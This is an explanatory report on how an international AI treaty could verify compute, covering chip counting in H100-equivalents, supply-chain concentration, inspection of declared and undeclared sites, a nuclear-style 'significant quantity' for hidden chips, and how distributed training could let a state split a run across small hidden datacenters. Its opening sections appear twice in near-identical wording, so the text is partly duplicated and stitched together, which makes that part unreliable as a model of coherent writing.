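# Verifying AI Compute: How a Treaty Could Count AI Chips and Find Datacenters

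## Why would a treaty count AI chips?

Compute verification means checking how much AI hardware a country holds, where it keeps that hardware and, in more ambitious schemes, what the hardware is doing. Researchers have proposed it for an international agreement on advanced AI, in which governments would promise to limit or supervise the largest AI projects and check each other's compliance by monitoring the specialised chips those projects need. No such agreement is in force, but the checks are worth studying first because the promises may depend on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, argues that states can miss out on deals they would all like because nobody can tell who is keeping them, much as two players in a prisoner's dilemma fail to cooperate.

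### Chips, clusters and datacenters

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a chip of this kind draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Consumer graphics cards do similar arithmetic. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes them from AI chips because the links between them are slower, which is a serious handicap when thousands of processors must work on one job.

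A server is a computer that holds several AI chips. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary datacenter. A cluster is a group of racks connected by a fast network. A datacenter is the building, or group of buildings, that houses one or more clusters along with their power supply and cooling. The distinction between a cluster and a datacenter matters because a state could hide an unreported cluster inside a datacenter it has reported.

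An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months as chips process huge amounts of data. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Most chips that can handle one of these jobs can also handle the other.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that much computation. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has an estimated capacity of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, so at full rated speed it would finish in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, though real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. The basic reason to count chips is that their number,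 multiplied by their speed and the time available, gives an upper limit on how much training a state can do, whatever its intentions.

Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them would be misleading. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on paper specifications and ignores, among other things, memory and the links between chips, so it can understate growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A cap written in H100e would have reflected only the 2.6-fold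 growth.

### Why hardware is easier to count than code, data or skill

AI also needs algorithms, data and skilled people, and a treaty could in principle restrict any of these. But code and data are impractical to count because anyone can copy them without leaving a trace. Shavit concedes that trained weights have the same problem, since copies of a forbidden model can spread undetected once someone has trained it. Engineers take their skills with them whenever they change jobs. A chip, by contrast, is in one place at a time, and nobody can make another without a chip factory. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also considered tracking electricity. They preferred chips because electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to pry into far more of a country's activities.

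The chips also come from very few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that each chip needs, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. China's Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025. At the end of that year, five companies owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's import data, which are based on customs and production records, indicate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between those two states alone would cover about four-fifths of it.

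AI chips also need large, visible infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including servers, networking and cooling. The 99 AI datacenters in Epoch AI's survey have a combined IT power (the electricity that the computing equipment itself can draw) of 15.7 gigawatts, an average of nearly 160 megawatts per site. All of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of the heat has to stand outdoors, where satellites can see it.

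AI chips are still not easy to count. Big clusters are hard to hide because of their bulk, but a few racks can sit in an ordinary commercial building. Chips also don't emit radiation that border detectors can pick up, as nuclear material does, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts this difference first among the limits of the nuclear comparison. Smugglers have taken advantage of it. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and the width of that range suggests how hard counting can be. It is also unclear exactly what should count as an "AI chip", because the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as the specialised chips, as Harack and colleagues point out. An agreement would have to cover those cards, require changes that make them much less useful for AI work, or accept that some AI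 compute will go uncounted.

### Number, place and use

Inspectors could want to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, and what they are computing. Papers on the subject divide these questions slightly differently, but all distinguish having hardware from using it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates a chip's location from its user and from its use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates unauthorised datacenters from unauthorised training.

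Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for by counting them. Suppose a state registers a cluster of 50,000 chips, and inspectors find every one of them. If the operator then starts a training run that the treaty forbids, the register is still correct. A closer look at the building wouldn't help much either, because, as Shavit observes, training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. To catch the forbidden run, inspectors would need evidence of the computation itself, such as activity logs, recordings of network traffic or a rerun of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

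Much of the literature on those techniques takes the count for granted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how to check what AI chips are doing, but assumes that inspectors have already located the vast majority of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, puts undeclared hardware "fully outside of the scope". Even perfect monitoring of every known chip gives no information about unknown ones. The rest of this report therefore covers how many chips there are and where they are, and discusses their use only where the count depends on it. Some agreements would require only number and location to be verified. If the rule is a limit on the size of datacenters, for example, inspectors don't need to know what runs in them.

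### A state that cheats only if it can look honest

How reliable the count must be depends on who might try to defeat it. Shavit uses a term from cryptography, "covert adversary", for a party that may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it still appears compliant to the other side. The standard assumption in this field is that the inspected party is a covert adversary with a state's resources, including hackers, engineers who can tamper with hardware, and influence over suppliers.

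This assumption makes the inspecting party's task easier in one respect, because it only has to make exposure likely enough to deter a calculating government from cheating, not make cheating impossible. A government that expels the inspectors also exposes itself. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation. How the other parties respond is a matter of enforcement, which is a separate problem.

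Verification is also harder because a calculating cheat will target the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of finding extra chips at a known site but only a 40% chance of finding a secret site, the regime's chance of catching a violation would be about 40%, because the cheat would build the secret site. Baker and colleagues give the rule of thumb that overall detection is about as good as detection at the weakest point. They add that this doesn't hold if a state spreads small violations over several points at once.

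The covert adversary is an idealisation, and I would not rely on it in every case. A government might misjudge its chances of being caught, or might accept being caught if it expected to gain a decisive lead before anyone could respond.

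## Why would a treaty count AI chips?

Compute verification means checking how much AI hardware a country has, where it is and, in more ambitious schemes, what it is being used for. Researchers have proposed it as a way to make an international agreement on advanced AI work. Governments would promise to limit or supervise the largest AI projects, and would check each other's compliance by monitoring the specialised chips those projects need. No such agreement is in force, but the checks are worth studying first because governments may not make the promises without them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that without verification states can miss out on deals they would otherwise want, much as two players in a prisoner's dilemma fail to cooperate.

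### Chips, clusters and datacenters

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a chip of this kind draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Consumer graphics cards do similar arithmetic, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats them separately because the links between them are slower, which is a serious handicap when thousands of processors must work on one job.

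A server is a computer that holds several AI chips. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary datacenter, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks on a shared fast network form a cluster. A datacenter is the building, or group of buildings, that houses one or more clusters along with their power supply and cooling. The distinction between a cluster and a datacenter matters because a state could hide an unreported cluster inside a reported datacenter.

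An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights over weeks or months. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Most chips that can run a model can also train one.

Training runs are measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that much computation. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has an estimated capacity of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, so at full rated speed it could do the same training run in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, though real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. The basic reason to count chips is that their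 number, multiplied by the speed of each and the time available, gives a ceiling on how much training a state can do, whatever its intentions.

Chips differ in speed, so a bare count of them would mislead. They are usually counted in H100-equivalents, or H100e, instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The measure uses on-paper specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it can understate growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute capacity, which is all that a cap written in H100e would have tracked, grew 2.6-fold.

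### Why hardware is easier to count than code, data or skill

AI also needs algorithms, data and skilled people, and a treaty could in principle restrict any of these. Code and data are nearly impossible to count, because anyone who has them can copy them without leaving a trace. Shavit concedes that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, copies of its weights can also spread undetected. Skill moves whenever an engineer changes jobs. A chip, by contrast, is in one place at a time, and nobody can make a second one without a chip factory. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also considered accounting for electricity, but preferred chips because electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would be more intrusive.

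Production and ownership of the chips are also concentrated in a few companies and countries. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that each chip needs, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. China's Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025. At the end of 2025, five companies held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's import data, so an agreement between those two states alone would cover about four-fifths of that compute.

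AI chips also take a lot of power and equipment to run. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including servers, networking and cooling. The 99 AI datacenters in its survey have a combined IT power (the electricity that the computing equipment itself can draw) of 15.7 gigawatts, or nearly 160 megawatts per site on average. Almost all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of the heat has to stand outdoors, where satellites can see it.

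Chips are still not easy to count. The argument from bulk applies to big clusters but is weaker for small ones, since a few racks can fit in an ordinary commercial building. Chips also don't give off radiation that border detectors can pick up, as nuclear material does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this difference first among the limits of the nuclear comparison. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, and the width of that range suggests how rough such counts still are. It is also hard to define which chips to count, because the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as the specialised chips, as Harack and colleagues point out. An agreement would have to cover those cards, limit their AI performance or accept the loophole.

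### Number, place and use

Inspectors might want to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, and what they are computing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish between where a chip is, who uses it, and what it is used for. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish between unauthorised datacenters and unauthorised training. The categories differ slightly, but both papers treat having the hardware and using it as separate questions.

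Inspectors can't tell from a count of chips what the chips are used for. Suppose a state registers a cluster of 50,000 chips, and inspectors find all of them in their racks. If the operator then starts a training run that the treaty forbids, the register is still correct. A closer look at the building wouldn't help much, because, as Shavit observes, training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. To catch the forbidden run, inspectors would need evidence about the computation itself, such as activity logs, recordings of network traffic, or a rerun of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

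Those techniques have their own literature, and some of it takes the count for granted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that inspectors have already located the vast majority of AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which deals with undeclared jobs on known clusters, puts undeclared hardware "fully outside of the scope". Because even perfect monitoring of known chips can't rule out hidden ones or show what they are doing, the rest of this report focuses on how many chips there are and where they are, and discusses their use only where the count depends on it. Some agreements would only require verifying number and location. For example, inspectors could check a limit on the size of datacenters without knowing what runs in them.

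### A state that cheats only if it can look honest

How good the count has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Shavit uses the term "covert adversary", from earlier work, for a party that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if the other side still believes it is complying. We therefore assume the inspected party is a covert adversary with a state's resources, including skilled hackers, engineers who can tamper with hardware, and influence over suppliers.

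If governments weigh the risks of cheating, the inspecting party only has to make exposure likely enough to deter them, not make cheating impossible. A government that expels the inspectors also exposes itself. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation. How the other parties respond is a separate problem of enforcement.

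The task is harder in another respect, because a calculating cheat looks for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of finding extra chips at a known site but only a 40% chance of finding a secret site, the regime's chance of catching a violation would be about 40%, because the cheat would build the secret site. Baker and colleagues offer this way of estimating the chance as a rule of thumb, and warn that it does not cover a state that spreads small violations over several points at once.

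The covert adversary is an idealisation. A real government might misjudge its chance of being caught, or might accept exposure if it expected a decisive lead before anyone could respond. Wasil and colleagues therefore want reliable warning signs that arrive before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Harack and colleagues also assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train one model across many small datacenters with little loss, and that better algorithms will quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. If either assumption holds, inspectors have to care about smaller sites and smaller stocks of chips.

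### Declared and undeclared hardware

The usual scheme begins with a declaration, in which the inspected state reports what AI chips it has and where. Inspectors can check the chips on that list or, if the list is too long, check a random sample and calculate how likely they are to have missed something. Finding chips the state left out is harder, because inspectors have no list to sample from and the chips could be anywhere in the country. An empty warehouse in one province is hardly evidence about warehouses in another.

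Baker, who later led the RAND paper, reviewed the record of nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency designed its first inspection system around facilities that states had declared. The system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failure in its strongest version.

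For undeclared sites, states rely on national technical means, their own tools for watching other states without entering their territory. The traditional ones are reconnaissance satellites and electronic surveillance, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes their use in arms control as routine. Wasil and colleagues use the term for any method a state can use without the other's permission, so they also include customs records, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues think such tools can show the broad outlines of a rival's investment in compute and power, and so discourage the rival from leaving sites off its declaration. They do not expect the tools to give reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's datacenters compute.

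### How the idea developed

The field is only a few years old. Baker's 2023 study concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no greater than those already managed in nuclear arms control. Someone would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. States would also have to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the will to do so.

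Shavit, then at Harvard, published a concrete design in the same year. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, owners would keep training records that could explain the snapshots, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Chip-producing countries would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could secretly buy extra chips and understate their total. Without this monitoring, the sampling would be worthless, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Shavit acknowledged that firms had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to find. Training runs small enough to use only these unmonitored chips could escape detection.

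In 2024, Wasil and colleagues expanded the list to ten methods, grouped by whether they need no cooperation, the suspected state's cooperation or the chip makers' cooperation. In November of that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a longer list by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. MIRI's *Summary* of it treats locating chips and checking their use as separate goals. It recommends focusing on tracking chips rather than datacenters, because many datacenters train no AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure, since it passes through a few bottlenecks.

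In the RAND paper, which followed in July 2025, Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims, a framework that later work has taken up. If all four are true, it follows that no large-scale use of AI compute has broken the rules. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

| Subgoal | What the inspecting party must establish | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
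| 1.A | Declared computing jobs took place as declared | Pass off one training run as another |
| 1.B | Declared jobs obey the rules | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval |
| 2.A | Declared clusters ran no large undeclared jobs | Run an extra job on registered chips |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Keep a datacenter, or many scattered chips, off the books |

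Counting chips belongs mainly to 2.B, but it also matters for 2.A, because accounting for a cluster's working hours requires knowing how many chips it holds.

Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually verify compliance in six largely independent ways: through security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the methods that rely on chips and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear.

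The Oxford report came out in the same month and is hopeful on the whole. Its main finding is that verifying many international AI agreements appears possible without speculative advances in technology. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify a project that pools AI resources for a shared goal. States could not yet verify rules on what datacenters compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. That judgment about datacenters applies to hardware that inspectors can reach and monitor. For undeclared sites, the report falls back on satellites and intelligence work.

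*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. Yet by the paper's analysis, the search for hidden chips is the first part of a regime to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how far the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could cooperate on verification.

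## How much hidden compute would matter?

No method of counting chips will find every chip, so the designers of a treaty have to decide how many hidden chips they can tolerate. Suppose satellites could reliably detect any secret stock above 50,000 chips. That would work well if a meaningful violation took 100,000 chips, but it would be nearly useless if one took 5,000. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in the 1970s and set a number for how much missing material would matter.

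### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state might build a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

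These numbers determine how much work inspectors do. Inspectors must visit a plant often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections, and it is already short of money, so any change is politically charged. The values were provisional from the start. An advisory group proposed them in 1977, along with targets for detection time, detection probability and false alarms, and described them all as guidelines for planning (Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

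A comparable threshold for chips would differ from the one for plutonium in two ways. First, it would need to specify a length of time as well as a number of chips, because a small stock of chips can do the work of a large one by running for longer. Waiting does not turn 4 kilograms of plutonium into 8. Second, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs.

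Nobody has yet settled how much hidden compute would matter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask whether a regime should monitor datacenters with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and conclude that there isn't enough information to decide. The answer depends largely on which activity the treaty is meant to prevent. The initial training of a large model takes the most compute, while a small trained model can run on a laptop. Counting chips would be hopeless if the danger came from running small models. The rest of this section assumes that it comes from training.

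### A worked example

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the utilisation (the share of rated speed that the chips achieve in practice), times the duration. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. For 5,000 of them at 40% utilisation over 180 days, or 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.56 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

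Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double the total, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the H100's rated 8-bit speed at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises two laws now in force that offer a comparison. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law bans training above its threshold, so the thresholds show where legislators wanted oversight to begin, which may be well below the point of danger. The table applies the worked example's assumptions to these thresholds and to two well-known models.

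| Yardstick | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 180 days | Time for 5,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 2 months |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,400 | 4 months |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 19 months |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 80,000 | 8 years |

So 5,000 hidden H100s could train a GPT-4-scale model in a few months, but would fall far short of the compute used in Grok 4's training run, the largest known according to Epoch AI. Some treaty proposals set much lower limits. Rahman cites one that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit the same cluster would pass in six days. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its numerical thresholds are only guesses.

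The table covers only the final training run, but a developer also uses compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. A secret project that had to discover everything for itself might need ten times the compute in the table. But a competitor who already knows what works could repeat the result with a fraction of the original compute. A state with its own AI industry would know a great deal, so I would not count on the need for experiments to protect a treaty.

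### What shrinks the quantity

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate of threefold improvement a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Most of the more recent estimates are higher, but they vary widely. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability, and gets an even higher figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running models and gets about threefold.

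The disagreement has large consequences for inspectors. A run that needs 5,000 H100s today would need 1,250 in two years at a twofold improvement a year, about 560 at threefold, 50 at tenfold, and 2 at fiftyfold. Inspectors could plausibly find a stock of 1,250 chips, but they could not find two.

A secret project might not get the full benefit, because some improvements work better at larger scale. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is of this kind, it favours whoever has the most chips. The other main explanation for progress is better training data, which would help a small project much more. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one called BERT,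 kept 97% of BERT's abilities for about 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right.

Chips are improving too, though more slowly. Rahman puts growth in computation per dollar at 1.37-fold a year. Scher and Thiergart put growth in computation per watt at 1.6-fold a year in 2024. At that rate, the electricity needed for a given run would fall by more than half in two years, making a secret site harder to spot. Both trends change what inspectors have to look for, though not the FLOP in a run. A limit written as a number of chips would loosen with each new generation, which is a good reason to write it in H100-equivalents.

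A treaty that slows AI progress would also give a cheat more time. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. When all three are growing fast, a long run is wasteful because someone who starts later with better tools will finish first. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman then supposes that a strict treaty cuts the rates to 6%, 50% and 3%, which raises T to 740 days. In that time, the 5,000 H100s in the worked example would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to exceed California's threshold. The cheat would also have to keep the run secret for two years, giving whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to expose it.

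### Splitting one large site into many small ones

In the example so far, the hidden chips form one cluster. Until recently, that was a safe assumption for any large training run, because the chips have to exchange so much data.

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the data. After each batch, every group has a list with a small correction for each weight in the model. The groups exchange lists, average them and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, says chips do this several times a second. Special cables can handle the traffic inside a datacenter, but the internet is too slow for it unless the method changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that,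 for a model with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

The main solution is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on many batches and then shares only the overall change to it. With 500 batches between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold and the model is only slightly worse. Developers can cut traffic further by rounding the numbers they send, or reduce waiting by sending data while the chips keep computing.

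The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them produces a worse model than training in one place would. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. Extending the same pattern to 10,000 sites implies a sixfold penalty, although nobody has tested it at that scale.

By the end of 2025, the largest runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The upper figure is roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Covenant-72B, the largest run Rahman lists in 2026, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the resulting model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

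Google has shown that the method also works across a large company's own datacenters. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a separate test, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), estimates that, for a smaller model, the method cuts the link two datacenters need to keep their chips busy 95% of the time from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also mixed different generations of chip in one run without harming the result, so inspectors can't ignore a country's older chips.

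None of these runs was close to the frontier, but Epoch AI thinks that much larger ones are technically feasible and that a shortage of chips is holding back the volunteer networks and start-ups in this field. A state with a hidden stock of chips wouldn't have that problem, and it could use much better connections than a volunteer's home broadband. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

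Scher and Thiergart show how distributed training makes verification harder. Without it, inspectors worried about a training run on 100,000 H100s would only need to look for datacenters that hold that many. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that systems of that size use as much power as a medium-sized city. But a distributed run could split the same chips among twenty datacenters of 5,000 each, drawing about 6 megawatts apiece. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could probably hide each of these datacenters.

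The loss of efficiency would do little to deter cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government determined to cheat would willingly pay 30% more. Extending Epoch AI's pattern to twenty sites gives a penalty of about 80%, and in Rahman's model, which assumes much slower connections, the cost is about three times that of a single site. Even if two-thirds of their work were wasted, 100,000 H100s would perform 2 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 180 days.

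Rahman concludes from simulations that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only clusters too small for any proposed registration rule. The simulations extrapolate a long way from experiments with at most 16 copies of fairly small models, and Rahman admits that the figures become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Spreading a project across small clusters is less efficient, which helps inspectors because the developer needs more chips in total. A registry covering most of the world's chips would make those extra chips hard to obtain, so Rahman ranks chip tracking among the best countermeasures. The significant quantity should apply to a country's whole hidden stock of chips, because a country could evade a limit on the size of each site by building more sites.

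### Which chips to count

Scher and Thiergart adopt the definition of an AI chip in American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether its maker markets it for datacenters. Manufacturers can respond to fixed limits by selling chips that fall below them, as Nvidia has done. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both their own speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 the United States dropped the test for links and relied on performance. The main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and the main limit is 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but moves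 data to and from memory faster than an H100 does.

A treaty that copied the export limit would have a serious gap, because it would not count chips designed to stay under that limit, such as Nvidia's H20. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 100,000 of them equal 15,000 H100s, nearly enough to reach California's threshold in 180 days. Export rules also change for commercial and diplomatic reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a new policy of selling China the H200, which is more capable than the H20, under licence conditions that are hard to enforce once the chips arrive. A treaty would do better to set a low minimum for each chip and then limit the total. Rahman would also require owners to register clusters above a certain amount of memory, because memory limits the size of model that a small cluster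 can train.

If the minimum is too low, the treaty starts to cover people's gaming computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that covering them is unnecessary. The essay defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Small chips have too little memory and communicate too slowly to be worth much in training. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many devices, the essay says, but it couldn't do so secretly.

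This argument is convincing for now, but it depends on how much consumer hardware exists. Plan A treats a doubling of consumer hardware production as the danger point. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Governments could then cap production or require manufacturers to make consumer chips unsuitable for training.

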